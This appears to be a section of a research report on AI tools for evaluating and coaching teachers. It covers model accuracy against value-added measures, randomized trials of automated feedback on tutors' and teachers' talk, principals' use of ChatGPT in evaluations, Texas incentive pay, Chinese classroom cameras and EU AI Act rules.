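The share for choice of model can be small even when the errors are large. It would be zero if all 16 models made the same large mistake. The figure therefore shows that these models were about equally poor on average, and a new model could still be better.

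Hardy and Kim attribute much of the error to training data the models share. This is plausible, because recordings of real lessons are rare online, partly to protect children's privacy, and many of the available lesson materials are of low quality. But the sources of variation that don't depend on the model or prompt (item, segment and their combination) account for only 0.14 of the variation in the table. The close agreement between the models' scores is stronger evidence for a common cause. The study did not test this directly by comparing models trained on different data.

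### Encoder models and value-added

Hardy had obtained a more encouraging result in October 2025 with the five encoder models he trained on NCTE ratings. He compared their scores with several value-added measures at successive stages of training. As the models came to agree more closely with the raters, the models' scores as a whole generally aligned better with student learning.

For some individual items, however, alignment with learning improved early in training and then declined, even though agreement with the raters was generally still improving. Hardy suggests that the models first learned general features of good teaching and then began to fit the raters' quirks on particular items. He concludes that perfect agreement with experts may be the wrong goal for a tool meant to predict student outcomes.

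The overall result is less useful to a district than it may seem. Hardy used canonical correlation analysis, which weights the 25 items and the value-added measures so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. An item's weight can be large, small or negative. A district that simply averaged the items would be weighting them equally and might find a weaker relationship or none. With so many weights to choose, the analysis can also find some alignment by chance.

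A coach has even less to go on, because the relationship with learning broke down for separate skills such as remediation and questioning.

The encoder results help show whether the generative models were limited by the transcripts, which may leave out too much for any model to predict learning. Hardy and Kim rebuilt Hardy's encoders and included them for comparison, to check that the task was possible using text alone. The encoders had been trained on human ratings, so the comparison can't show how a generative model would perform after similar training.

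### Is value-added a fair yardstick?

Hardy calls value-added measures the current gold standard for estimating teachers' effects on achievement. Many teachers and researchers would object to that description, and the dispute has reached the courts. One problem is that a teacher's estimate falls if several children in the class have a difficult year for reasons that don't appear in the records.

The MET project's experiment gives some support to value-added measures, because its combined measure included achievement gains. That support is weaker for individual teachers than for groups of teachers. Hardy and Kim compare the precision of value-added measures to the precision of predicting a baseball pitcher's earned run average from one year to the next.

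To deal with the noise, Hardy and Kim used value-added measures from two tests in the NCTE data, the state's and one that the NCTE researchers gave, so the results don't depend on a single exam. They also corrected for measurement error, much as Hardy had in *All that Glitters*, but used the tau between the two value-added measures as the reliability of those measures. The correction can't change the sign of a relationship.

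They also checked whether the trained raters' scores had a positive relationship with value-added, using several methods that limit the influence of extreme values. Behavior Management, Instructional Dialogue and imprecise language passed every check, but remediation did not. The negative result for remediation is harder to interpret than the others because even the trained raters' scores had no clear relationship with learning.

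Noise alone is a poor explanation for the models' negative tau across seven items, because random errors in value-added would push tau toward zero, not below it. The models may, for example, give higher scores to a style of talk that is more common in classes that gain less, or value-added itself may be biased.

Another difficulty is that a transcript segment covers at most 15 minutes, while value-added covers a year of teaching. A teacher can teach one segment badly in an otherwise excellent year. Hardy and Kim accept that any relationship at this level must be small, but they expect better teaching to go with better results across thousands of observations. In a further analysis, they adjusted for how typical each segment was of the teacher's other work, along with class size, students' earlier achievement, poverty and other factors. The negative averages in the earlier table come from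 this analysis.

Some of those adjustments are debatable. One removes differences associated with teachers' mathematical knowledge, although that knowledge surely affects their lessons. The number of scores can also make the results look more precise than they are. Sixteen models and three prompts produce 48 scores for one item in one segment, but they don't add any teachers, and all the segments from one teacher's year have the same value-added estimates.

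Teaching also has aims that a mathematics test doesn't measure. Parents may want a teacher who makes their child less afraid of mathematics or better at listening to other children, and Hardy cites research on teachers' effects on students' attitudes and behavior. A warm classroom can be valuable even if Positive Climate is only weakly related to test gains. A model could in principle rate such qualities well and still have a tau of zero with value-added.

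The generative models also matched the experts poorly, which weakens this objection because the experts' rubrics cover more than test preparation. A district that rejects value-added as a benchmark would still have to name another outcome and show that the scores predict it before using them for high-stakes decisions.

### Newer models and the search for a replication

Companies have released much stronger models since Hardy and Kim chose their 16. Hardy and Kim claim only that simple prompts are not enough at present, not that language models can never evaluate teaching. But they doubt that larger models trained on more of the same data would solve the problem, and they put the burden of proof on the people who build classroom tools.

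Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, which supports that doubt, although their evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice questions. However, none of Hardy and Kim's prompts included lessons that people had already scored, while GPT-5 received such examples in the Hong Kong kindergarten study. It is not known whether these examples, or models that also process sound and video, would turn a negative relationship between model scores and student learning into a positive one.

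Nobody appears to have published a replication with newer models and value-added data. *From Scoring to Explanations* compares scores only with human ratings. *Edustories* (2026) comes closer by testing whether six openly available models could predict the success of a teacher's intervention from written accounts of the classroom problem and what the teacher did about it. It judges success by the outcome recorded for each case, such as whether a student's behavior improved, rather than by measured gains in achievement.

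The shortage of data makes replication difficult. According to Hardy and Kim, only two major studies have both ratings of teaching and measures of learning, the NCTE study and the MET project, and the MET data are not public. *Language Models in the Classroom*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, points out that education researchers keep reusing data sets that are more than a decade old, including NCTE. Hardy's two studies of value-added thus rely on the same classes. At least two organizations are trying to collect new data that link lessons, ratings and learning.

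## Trials of automated feedback for coaching

A tool that can't rank teachers reliably might still help them teach better. Researchers have tested this in trials that randomly assigned who got automated feedback. Dorottya Demszky of Stanford University, who co-wrote the 2023 study of ChatGPT as a coach, led or co-led the main trials. She also helped develop the measures used in those trials. Much of the evidence therefore comes from one research group.

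### Generated suggestions for volunteer tutors

*Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,030 volunteer tutors on Schoolhouse.world, a free online tutoring platform. In spring 2024 the tutors, mostly high school students, taught groups of up to ten learners in two four-week courses for the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission test.

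A third of the tutors got no feedback. Before their next session, the others got a private report showing their share of the talk, the proportion of learners who took part, and up to three moments from the transcript. About half of the reports also had suggestions written by GPT-4 Turbo. For half of the tutors who got reports, the learners also saw how much of the talk had come from their group.

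Tutors in the feedback groups asked for learners' ideas 8% more often than the control group and built on what learners said 9% more often. Their learners expressed reasoning 15% more often. The reports never included a count of learners' reasoning, so tutors weren't simply raising a number they could see. The gain in reasoning was small in absolute terms, at about one extra instance from the whole group every three or four sessions.

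Tutors in the control group did 91.5% of the talking, and feedback didn't change that share. Showing learners their group's share of the talking made no difference either. One learner said the group's figure hardly changed when he talked more.

Practice-test scores didn't improve, although they had improved in a smaller pilot on the same platform. The control group's average score was 0.65, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.017 to 0.003. If the scores are shares of questions answered correctly, an average gain of even one percentage point is unlikely. Demszky and colleagues had no results from the SAT itself.

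They also had no record of who opened the reports. All 17 tutors interviewed said they had read theirs, typically for two to five minutes, but a member of the platform's staff conducted the interviews. In the second course, only 20 of 342 tutors received the first report because of a fault, which probably made the measured effects smaller.

In interviews, three tutors said they had stopped asking "any questions?" and started asking "what questions do you have?" The developers had put that advice in GPT-4 Turbo's prompt, so the interviews link a generated suggestion to a change in the tutors' wording. But every tutor who got suggestions also got statistics, so the trial can't show how much the suggestions added.

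Demszky and colleagues also summarize a 2024 trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests what novice tutors could say next during a session. Students whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gains were larger for students of lower-rated tutors. This is stronger evidence of learning, but the trial tested help during a session, not feedback on a finished lesson.

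### How a program measures uptake

Uptake means building on what a student said, for example by rephrasing it or asking about it. *M-Powering Teachers* (Demszky and Liu, 2023) describes a model that learned to detect uptake without human ratings of teaching. It was trained to distinguish real exchanges from scrambled ones, in which the reply came from elsewhere. If a student said, "I added 30 to 70," the real reply might be "Where did the 70 come from?" and the scrambled one "Please turn to your partner."

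The trained model then scores each new pair of student and teacher utterances from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that the teacher was responding to that student's words. The program counts each score above 0.8 as an instance of uptake and divides the count by the length of the session. If the pairs in a 40-minute session score 0.95, 0.91, 0.85, 0.62 and 0.30, the teacher has three instances of uptake, or 4.5 an hour.

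Unlike a rubric score, this number does not measure the quality of the reply. Suppose a student says that one third plus one quarter is two sevenths, and the teacher answers, "Yes, you added the tops and the bottoms." The reply would probably count as uptake because it is so specific to the student's words, even though it confirms a mistake. An MQI rater scoring remediation would look for an attempt to correct the misconception.

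An uptake count also lacks a rubric's levels, so it can't show whether 4.5 instances an hour is too few for a lesson spent mostly on a written test. Demszky and Liu cite research linking uptake to better educational outcomes, but a counted reply isn't necessarily a good one.

### Mentors and instructors online

Demszky and Liu tested feedback on uptake with 414 mentors on Polygence, a paid platform where high school students do research projects, mostly with graduate students as mentors. Demszky has a financial relationship with the company. The researchers randomly assigned 192 mentors to get feedback and 222 to get none. After each session, mentors in the feedback group could open a private page with their talk time, examples of their uptake, a box for reflections and the full transcript.

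The feedback raised uptake by 9%, from about 6.0 to 6.5 instances an hour, and reduced the mentors' share of the talk from 72% to 69%. Mentors who started with below-average uptake generally improved more.

Students of mentors in the feedback group were slightly more willing to recommend the program (by 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10) and more excited about their academic future (by 0.4 points). They didn't rate their mentors higher or publish more of their work. Students answered the question about their academic future in only 407 of 622 projects, so differences in who replied may have affected that result. Polygence had no test scores or grades.

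Among mentors who could see the feedback, 84% opened it at least once. The share who opened it fell from 74% after the first session to 50% after the third and about 30% after the eighth. The effect on uptake still lasted through most of the project, perhaps because mentors needed only a few reports to change a habit.

An earlier trial used the same tool with 1,136 instructors in a free online programming course. In *Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers’ Uptake of Student Ideas?*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2023) found 13% more uptake among instructors who got an email reminder to check their feedback than among those who got no reminder. There were also signs that their students were more satisfied and completed more assignments.

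### Ordinary classrooms

Online sessions have clear sound and few students. Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers’ Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms*, tested feedback in physical classrooms in Utah during the 2022–23 school year. The feedback covered focusing questions, which probe a student's thinking, such as "What do you think Kara means?" A question like "What is the slope of this line?" only leads the class toward an answer.

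The researchers randomly assigned 523 users of TeachFX, an app that records and analyzes lessons, to a treatment or control group. They analyzed data from the 224 who taught mathematics or science in their own classrooms and had made enough usable recordings. Both groups received the app's standard feedback on matters such as talk time. The treatment group also got an insight page in the app and a weekly email with a count of their focusing questions and up to three good examples. The trial therefore measured the benefit of adding this feedback to the standard feedback, not the benefit of automated feedback compared with none.

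Teachers in the treatment group asked 27 focusing questions an hour, compared with 23 in the control group, an increase of 20%. Student talk, student reasoning and uptake showed no statistically significant change. For student reasoning, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 10% to a rise of about 55%, so the study can't rule out a worthwhile gain. It had no data on what students learned.

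Between 53% and 65% of teachers opened the email in a given week, and 76% opened at least one. Only 43% viewed the page in the app. Of the seven treatment-group teachers interviewed, three clearly remembered the emails.

In testing, the program that detected focusing questions found 55% of them, and 80% of the utterances it flagged were correct. If a teacher asked 20 focusing questions, it would flag about 14 utterances, 11 of them correctly. Two experienced mathematics coaches chose the examples for the emails, so teachers who read only the emails saw few of these mistakes. Teachers did notice errors in the transcripts, and 12 of the 13 interviewed described them as a barrier to using the app. On average, the app transcribed only 41% of student talk.

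Technical problems can stop people from using a tool. The education charity Room to Read piloted an AI coaching app in 20 schools in the Indian state of Jharkhand until April 2026. Teachers liked the instant feedback, but video uploads failed so often that some teachers gave up trying to upload.

### Talk time during the lesson

In *Does Feedback on Talk Time Increase Student Engagement?* (2024), Demszky, Wang and colleagues tested a meter that appeared on screen during one-to-one mathematics tutoring. The trial involved 742 tutors and 1,266 students on CueMath, an online platform based in India. After 20 minutes, after 40 minutes and at the end, the meter showed the student's share of the talk:

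student talk ratio = student speaking time / (student speaking time + tutor speaking time)

If the student spoke for 20 minutes and the tutor for 25, the ratio is 44%. The formula leaves out silence, so a tutor can raise the ratio by talking less, even if the student doesn't talk more. For example, if the student talks for 10 minutes and the tutor cuts their own talk from 15 minutes to 10, the ratio rises from 40% to 50%.

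The researchers randomly assigned tutors to have no meter, a meter only they could see, or one the student could also see. The last two columns show the change from having no meter.

| Outcome per session | No meter | Only the tutor sees it | Tutor and student see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student talk ratio | 43.0% | +5.7 points | +6.1 points |
| Student talk | 10.1 minutes | +0.7 minutes | +1.8 minutes |
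| Tutor talk | 12.5 minutes | −1.7 minutes | −0.9 minutes |
| Instances of student reasoning | 1.65 | +0.21 | +0.40 |

The ratio rose by almost the same amount in both groups. It rose mostly because tutors talked less when only they saw the meter, and because students talked more when they could see it too. Student reasoning rose significantly only when students could see the meter, but the difference between the two groups' estimates for reasoning could be due to chance.

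The meter appeared automatically, so tutors didn't have to open a report. Tutors in both meter groups also got training on how to draw students out, but the control group didn't, so the results reflect the training as well as the meter. CueMath had no comparable measure of learning across its regions. One tutor complained that the meter flashed a warning even when a new concept needed explaining, and said it sometimes "hampers the learning".

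The contrast with the SAT courses makes sense because a student alone with a tutor controls half of the conversation, while one learner in a group of ten can barely change the group's figure.

### Studies without results yet

*Can AI Tell How Well Teachers Notice?* (Narang, 2026) describes a study of professional noticing, which means observing how a child is thinking, interpreting it and deciding what to do next. Researchers at Rowan University and the University of Kentucky plan to recruit about 100 elementary teachers and 50 trainees, who will respond to classroom videos and a writing assignment. Experts and commercial AI tools, including Claude and ChatGPT, will score the same responses, and the researchers will ask teachers how they use the AI feedback. Data collection with teachers begins in spring 2027.

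*AI-Powered Professional Learning Communities* (Schmitt, 2026) is a registered trial of AI feedback on teachers' team meetings rather than their lessons. Half of the 40 to 60 teams will get feedback on recordings of their meetings, and the other half will assess themselves. The trial runs until 2028.

### Why a coaching benefit doesn't validate a score

The completed trials show that offering feedback can change what teachers and tutors do on average. They didn't test whether the measurements are accurate enough to support decisions about individual teachers.

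Random assignment makes measurement error much less of a problem for a trial than for a personnel decision. If a program misses 45% of focusing questions in both groups, the groups' averages are still comparable. But if two teachers each ask 20 focusing questions, and the program finds 14 in a quiet classroom and 8 in a noisy one, a ranking would put the first teacher far ahead only because her room was quieter. Both teachers can still learn from rereading three of their own questions.

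These measures change when teaching changes, which is some evidence of their validity. But a measure can detect a 20% difference between two groups of about a hundred teachers and still be too noisy to compare two individual teachers.

The behaviors were also narrow. Teachers in Utah asked more focusing questions, but nothing else the researchers measured clearly improved, so paying teachers for those questions would reward a change with no demonstrated benefit to students. Teachers also had little reason to game the count while only they saw the results.

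Participation was also largely voluntary. A raffle for $250 gift cards encouraged the Utah teachers to record lessons, but they chose which ones and could ignore any report they distrusted. If the results affected their contracts, teachers would have good reason to record only their best lessons, and some might stop recording altogether. Three of the 13 teachers interviewed in Utah were already hesitant because they worried about privacy and evaluation, and a coach there said teachers wondered whether principals could see their data. High-stakes use could therefore undo the coaching benefit that seemed to justify it. Demszky told Education Week (2023) that bringing her tool into schools would require careful thought about who could access the data.

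### The cost of bad advice

Mistakes in coaching are cheap only if teachers can recognize them and ignore them.

In *AI-enhanced coaching*, Hill, Malamut and colleagues (2026) describe a small test in which Heather Hill gave ChatGPT 5.1 the transcripts of three mathematics lessons that experts had rated low, medium and high. The model analyzed the low-rated lesson much as the experts had and made suggestions they agreed with. For the medium-rated lesson, it suggested telling students to "move the decimal point two places left" to turn a percent into a decimal. Hill's team preferred to explain why the two forms have the same value.

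ChatGPT gave its worst advice on the best lesson. It treated productive discussions between students as digressions, and it criticized the teacher for accepting several answers to questions that had several correct answers. It also recommended "concise, step-by-step directions", which would have left students with less thinking to do. When asked to use MQI, it gave better advice but judged the lesson too harshly. Three lessons are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that fluent advice can make good teaching worse.

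ChatGPT's suggestions in 2023 mostly repeated what teachers were already doing, which wasted time but did little damage. Correct advice is more useful when it is specific, but specific advice can also do more harm if it is wrong. If a model suggested adding step-by-step directions to a task, an experienced teacher might see that they would spoil it, while a trainee could take the suggestion as a correction.

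Novices may also benefit most from automated feedback. *A Pair of Ears in Every Lesson?* (2026), a paper on AI feedback for trainee teachers in England, notes that a trainee may teach thirty lessons between formal observations. In *The Role of Automated Post-Rehearsal Feedback on Pre-Service Mathematics Teacher Questioning*, 27 trainees asked more probing questions over three rounds in a chat simulator with automated feedback. All of them got the feedback, so practice alone could explain the improvement.

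The Schoolhouse.world tutors show how readily beginners can adopt advice. The recommended phrase, "What questions do you have?", was sensible, but if the developers had put a bad recommendation in the prompt, the platform would have sent it to hundreds of tutors, and some would probably have adopted it.

A human coach can catch some of these errors. In a 2024 pilot that Hill and colleagues describe, nine coaches used automated reports in 41 conversations with teachers. When the software mislabeled a remark, coaches worked around the error or used it to explain what the label meant. One coach noticed that a teacher's focusing questions didn't always lead to student reasoning, and the coach and teacher searched the transcript for the cause. Over half of the coaches said the software saved them time. But coaching costs more than $3,000 per teacher per year, so requiring a coach to review every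 report would give up much of the savings from automated feedback. A trial could compare novice teachers who get AI advice directly with those who get it through a coach, and count how often each group acts on bad suggestions.

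## How schools already use AI in teacher evaluation

The coaching trials tested feedback meant to help people teach, not to rate them. But some administrators have begun using AI in formal evaluations, typically a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, to tidy their notes, draft the written evaluation and sometimes suggest a score. Using AI to rate a class directly from a recording seems to be much rarer in formal evaluation, and the clearest reports of it come from Chinese universities.

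### From an observer's notes to a suggested score

Melinda Garrick, an assistant principal at Pelham Lab High School in the Bronx, uses ChatGPT to help write her observation reports, according to Government Technology's *AI for Teacher Evaluations*. She watches the lesson herself and takes "low-inference" notes, which record what people say and do without judging it. She then has ChatGPT compare the notes with the Danielson rubric, suggest a rating and write matching feedback, which she edits for her final report. She estimates that this halves the time she spends on the write-up. Her principal and teachers know she does this, but the school has no set policy.

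Her routine combines several tasks that require different amounts of judgment. Suppose an observer writes, "T asks why 3/4 > 2/3. 4 hands up." Tidying the notes would turn this into a sentence stating that the teacher asked why three quarters is greater than two thirds and that four students raised their hands. A drafted evaluation might add that the question called for reasoning but few students took part, and a suggested score might be 2 out of 4 for questioning. But the notes don't include the class size, and if the class had six students, most took part. The observer would know that and could correct the draft, but only if she noticed the mistake.

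The accuracy studies tested models on transcripts and recordings, so their results may not apply when a model rates a teacher from an administrator's notes. Notes could make scoring easier because an experienced observer has already picked out what matters, but they also contain the observer's biases. A principal who thinks a teacher is disorganized may write down every late start and leave out the lessons that began on time. If ChatGPT then gave the teacher a low rating, it would look like a second opinion even though it was based on the principal's impression.

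Rob Weil runs the National Academy for AI Instruction, which the American Federation of Teachers union founded. He told Government Technology that using AI to evaluate teachers is premature because the tools don't understand classroom relationships or context. He also objects to administrators using it without telling teachers. Hardy and Fong's team likewise advises against high-stakes use.

Jennifer Lawson, who coordinates instructional technology for Northville Public Schools in Michigan, wants AI to document what happens in the classroom so that the administrator can pay attention to the lesson. Unlike Garrick, who observes the lesson and uses AI to help judge it, Lawson would leave the judgment to a person. Her approach avoids a suggested score, but it depends on a good recording.

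Tech & Learning's *AI-Assisted Teacher Evaluations* is a first-person account of drafting evaluations with a chatbot. The writer first removes names and identifying dates from the evidence. One prompt then asks for three sentences of feedback "from the principal", based on the teacher's discussion of her lesson plan, so the chatbot drafts the principal's opinion of the plan as well as the wording.

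### How many principals do this

The only available count of examples comes from *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, a report from the research organization RAND by Kaufman, Woo and colleagues. In spring 2024, 58% of the 3,631 principals surveyed said they used AI in their jobs. Those principals were asked for one example of how they used it, and they gave 1,942 usable answers. About 150 described evaluating teachers or giving them feedback, such as by summarizing observation notes, creating templates, or drafting observation reports and improvement plans. One principal said that AI provided a starting point for each section and halved the paperwork.

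Those 150 principals are about 8% of those who gave an example and 4% of everyone surveyed. The true share was probably higher, because a principal who used AI for both newsletters and evaluations might have mentioned only the newsletters. Kaufman and colleagues warn that the written answers don't show how common each use is nationally. They didn't report how many principals asked for a suggested score or had AI analyze a recording of a lesson, and nobody else appears to have counted them.

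The count is also more than two years old. In the 2023–24 school year, a quarter of English, mathematics and science teachers used AI for planning or teaching. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* (Barnard, Fesler and Loeb) cites a 2025 RAND survey in which 53% of teachers of those subjects used it for instructional tasks. If principals' use has grown about as fast, AI-assisted evaluations are now much more common than in 2024. Harvard researchers surveyed teachers and principals about AI in spring 2025, but RAND's *Educator AI Policies and Challenges Survey, Spring 2025* lists no available data.

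Only 18% of principals in the 2024 survey said their school or district had issued any guidance on AI, and 5% said the guidance covered non-teaching staff, who include most evaluators. In the highest-poverty schools, 13% of principals reported some guidance, compared with 25% in the lowest-poverty schools. By spring 2025, according to eSchool News, 45% of principals said their schools or districts had AI policies. That figure would include policies that cover students' homework but don't mention evaluations.

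There is less evidence about trust. In the RAND survey, 70% of principals said data privacy concerns influenced whether or how they used AI. In Frontline Education's *Navigating AI Adoption* (2025), 61% of principals supported AI in schools, and 72% of administrators supported AI tools for school leaders. Frontline sells software for managing teacher evaluations. Also, an administrator could support AI for scheduling without wanting it to score lessons. No comparable survey seems to have asked teachers whether they would accept a chatbot's suggested rating.

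### What vendors say about saving time

Companies now sell AI tools for teacher observation. Guhlin's *Make T-TESS Observations Less Painful with Gen AI* lists eight products that districts could consider for the Texas Teacher Evaluation and Support System (T-TESS). According to one vendor, Sibme, a Texas principal halved an observation process that had taken six to seven hours. Supporters of another product say a principal cut post-observation work from three hours to 20 or 30 minutes. Guhlin treats Sibme's examples as vendor evidence that justifies a trial, not as independent research. Faster write-ups also don't show that the ratings are accurate.

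eSchool News' *We built evaluation for accountability* quotes an administrator who still spent 45 minutes rewriting chatbot drafts to fit the district's rubric. The article's author is an education technology executive who argues for specialized software, so the complaint also supports a sales pitch. But it does suggest that time savings vary a lot between users.

On its blog, Sibme describes summarizing notes as a basic feature and criticizes such tools for still relying on a single classroom visit. The criticism is reasonable, but vendors also have an incentive to sell schools tools that do more than help with writing.

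### How an observation score becomes pay in Texas

In Strong and colleagues' small study, T-TESS was one of the systems whose scores had almost no correlation with students' gains. According to the Texas Education Agency's *T-TESS Update and Pilot Recruitment* (2026), 89% of the state's public school systems use T-TESS. Its scores can affect pay through the Teacher Incentive Allotment, which gives a district extra money each year for every teacher with a state designation.

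An appraiser rates the teacher from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions of classroom practice. As a Texas district's staff page, *Teacher Observations*, explains, the eight ratings are then added and divided by eight. The district combines this average with a measure of student growth to decide whether the teacher qualifies for a designation. Texas Education Agency's *TIA Guidebook* (2026) gives this formula for the money:

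allotment = base amount + (multiplier × campus's average student point value)

The point value runs from 0 to 4 and is higher for schools that are rural or have more students from poor neighborhoods. The table gives the state's performance standards and the allotment for a school with a value of 2.

| Designation | Observation average | Students meeting growth targets | Allotment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
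| Acknowledged | 3.5 | 50% | $6,000 |
| Recognized | 3.7 | 55% | $10,000 |
| Exemplary | 3.9 | 60% | $17,000 |
| Master | 4.5 | 70% | $24,000 |

These standards are guidelines, and each district sets its own cutoffs. Suppose a district uses the state's figures, and 58% of a teacher's students meet their growth targets. If she gets five 4s and three 3s, her average is 3.63 and she qualifies as Acknowledged. If the appraiser changes one 3 to a 4, her average rises to 3.75 and she qualifies as Recognized, which brings in another $4,000 a year. A designation lasts five years, so one rating on one dimension could be worth $20,000.

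She might not receive all of it. The district must spend at least 90% of the allotment on pay for teachers and other instructional staff at her school, but it can share the money among them. In the guidebook's example, the designated teacher gets 60%, which would be $2,400 of the extra $4,000.

Texas Tech University checks each district's observation and growth data, and the state agency reviews the system as a whole. These checks are more likely to catch a district that inflates its scores than to catch a single mistaken rating. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces $750 Million In Teacher Incentive Allotment Awards* (2026) reports that the year's awards total more than $750 million for over 65,000 teachers, or roughly $11,500 each.

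The guidebook allows AI in these observations "only to enhance, not determine, ratings or feedback". The human appraiser must make the final decision, based on what he or she saw in the classroom. The Texas Education Agency had already included the same passage in its September 2025 edition, so the rule covered much of the 2025–26 school year. Observations from that year count toward the designations that districts submit in fall 2026.

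This wording doesn't clearly prohibit an appraiser from using a score suggested by AI. An appraiser who asks a chatbot for a rating, gets a 4, thinks it over and enters a 4 has arguably complied. The district then reports the rating for each dimension, and no one can tell from the 4 that a chatbot suggested it.

There is no documented case of an AI-suggested rating affecting a Texas award. If the vendors' accounts are right, AI has probably helped with the paperwork behind some awards. The other documented use is by teachers preparing for a classroom visit. On its page, the district tells teachers who need ideas for an observed lesson to "Ask ChatGPT."

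### Cameras in Chinese universities

Universities in China are trying systems that use classroom cameras to track attendance and attention, according to Sixth Tone's *Heads Up! Can China’s AI Classrooms Really Tell When Students Are Learning?* (2026). One measure is the "head-up rate", or how often students look at the instructor. Systems may also measure participation in discussions, mobile device use and how many students sit in the front rows.

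Nanjing University scaled back its pilot in November 2026 after an outcry over a 31.5-million-yuan ($4.72 million) upgrade to 113 classrooms. Screenshots of recorded classes had appeared online with attendance figures, and critics objected that students had not consented. The university said it was testing the system to track attendance and provide data for professional and curriculum development. It denied collecting biometric data for unauthorized facial recognition or linking attendance records to grades.

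Students at Jiangnan University and Southern Medical University told reporters that staff had said head-up rates, interactions and front-row seating were becoming part of teachers' evaluations. This is the most direct report of automated classroom measurements counting toward a teacher's evaluation, but it is secondhand and does not come from a published policy.

A rubric score from a transcript depends on what the teacher and students said, but a head-up rate measures only where students are looking. Suppose 30 of 40 students are watching the lecturer, for a rate of 75%. If she asks everyone to work through a proof on paper, the rate may fall close to zero while the students are thinking hard. Using a better camera to measure the rate more accurately wouldn't make it a better measure of teaching.

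A transcript would also leave out those minutes of silent work, but a teacher scored against a rubric can at least point to a question in the transcript and argue that it deserved a higher score. She can't tell from a low head-up rate what was wrong with the class.

### Which risks have already appeared

Reusing coaching data for evaluation is still a predicted risk in US schools, with no documented case. It would be easy because some companies sell both coaching and evaluation tools. Sibme's platform combines formal observations with video coaching, and Guhlin's list includes TeachFX, the app from the Utah coaching trial. A principal who was unsure about a teacher's rating might only need permission to open the coaching files.

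Lin Ping, a lecturer in Anhui province, told reporters that any staff member who logged in to her university's monitoring system could at first see every instructor's records. The university limited access to teachers and senior administrators after objections. The case shows a failure of access control rather than the reuse of coaching data, because the records came from monitoring and did not include private coaching notes.

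Administrators may defer to a suggested score, but this too is only a prediction in schools. Garrick says she edits what ChatGPT gives her, but no one has published figures on how often administrators change its ratings. Such figures would be hard to interpret. If an administrator changed 5 ratings out of 100, the other 95 might have been right, or she might have stopped checking carefully. There is good reason to worry, because working out every rating independently would use up some of the time administrators hope to save with the tool.

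Han Yanyan, a lecturer at a university in southern China, told reporters that she changed her teaching to suit the monitoring after finding cameras in her classroom. She gave up her icebreaking jokes, stuck closely to the textbook, and kept telling students, "Heads up, look at me," which disrupted her teaching. She didn't know whether the camera data would count in her annual review. Her anxiety eased after several months, when she saw that the university had not disciplined any of her colleagues over the data.

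Han's account concerns cameras, and there is no similar report yet from teachers whose lessons a language model scores against a rubric. Teachers also prepare special lessons for human observers, but an observer leaves, while a recording system can run in every class. If pay depended on a count of focusing questions, like the one in the Utah trial, a teacher could ask "What do you think Kara means?" and move on without waiting for an answer, and the program could still count the question.

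## Laws and agreements that govern scoring teachers with AI

Legislators had other workplaces in mind when they wrote most of the rules that apply to AI scores for teachers. In the European Union, the main rule is a general law on AI. In the United States, teachers rely on the Constitution's guarantee of due process and on state employment, evaluation and privacy laws.

### How the EU classifies evaluation software

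The EU's AI Act allows "high-risk" systems but sets extra duties for them. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including monitoring or evaluating people's performance and behavior at work. These systems are classed as high-risk because they can appreciably affect workers' careers, livelihoods and rights, according to a recital of the Act (*Recital 57*, Future of Life Institute).

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system that systematically evaluates people's work as high-risk even if the result doesn't affect their pay or other contract terms. Having a person make the final decision doesn't change the classification, which depends on the use the provider (usually the developer) intends. One example close to teaching is an online platform that combines student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality into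 a score for each tutor, and suspends tutors who stay below 4 out of 5 for three weeks.

The Act exempts systems that only do a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, look for patterns in past decisions or prepare for an assessment. But a system loses the exemption if it profiles people, which includes using personal data to evaluate how well someone does a job. A program that scores a teacher's recorded lesson seems to profile the teacher.

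The table applies the draft's reasoning to classroom observation.

| Use of AI | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Feedback that only the teacher receives | Not high-risk, unless designed to pressure teachers to produce more |
| Correcting the language of a finished evaluation | Exempt if the rating and conclusions stay the same |
| Suggesting a rating from a principal's notes | High-risk |
| Scoring a recorded lesson for the principal | High-risk |
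| Transcribing lessons for a scoring program | High-risk as part of the whole system |

The high-risk classification largely matches the distinction between formative and high-stakes use, but it is strict. A tool that monitors work to support the worker stays out of the high-risk class only if it flags problems to the worker and nobody else in the organization. Flagging them to a coach employed by the school would therefore make the tool high-risk. This could discourage schools from involving coaches, who can catch bad advice from the software.

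The exemption for improving finished work is also narrow. In an example on the European Commission's *Employment* page, managers assign ratings and write their justifications, an AI system tidies the language, and the managers check the result. A chatbot that turns rough notes into an evaluation does more than tidy language. If Melinda Garrick, the Bronx assistant principal who has ChatGPT suggest ratings, worked in the EU, this exemption would probably not cover that use.

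General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because their providers may not intend them for rating staff. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organization that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A school that set up a chatbot to rate its teachers could therefore become responsible for the chatbot's testing and risk management. It is less clear whether a principal who types a single prompt has changed the system's purpose.

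The guidelines were still a draft in August 2026, according to Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

### What schools in the EU will owe teachers

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life by identifying foreseeable harms, reducing them, and testing the system against measures chosen in advance. For a scoring program, one foreseeable harm is harsher ratings for some groups of teachers, which Hardy found in his audit of GPT models. Article 14 requires a design that lets a person understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it.

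The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the duties of the organization that uses the system. A school would have to:

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- inform teachers and their representatives before using the system
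- tell teachers when the system helps to make decisions about them

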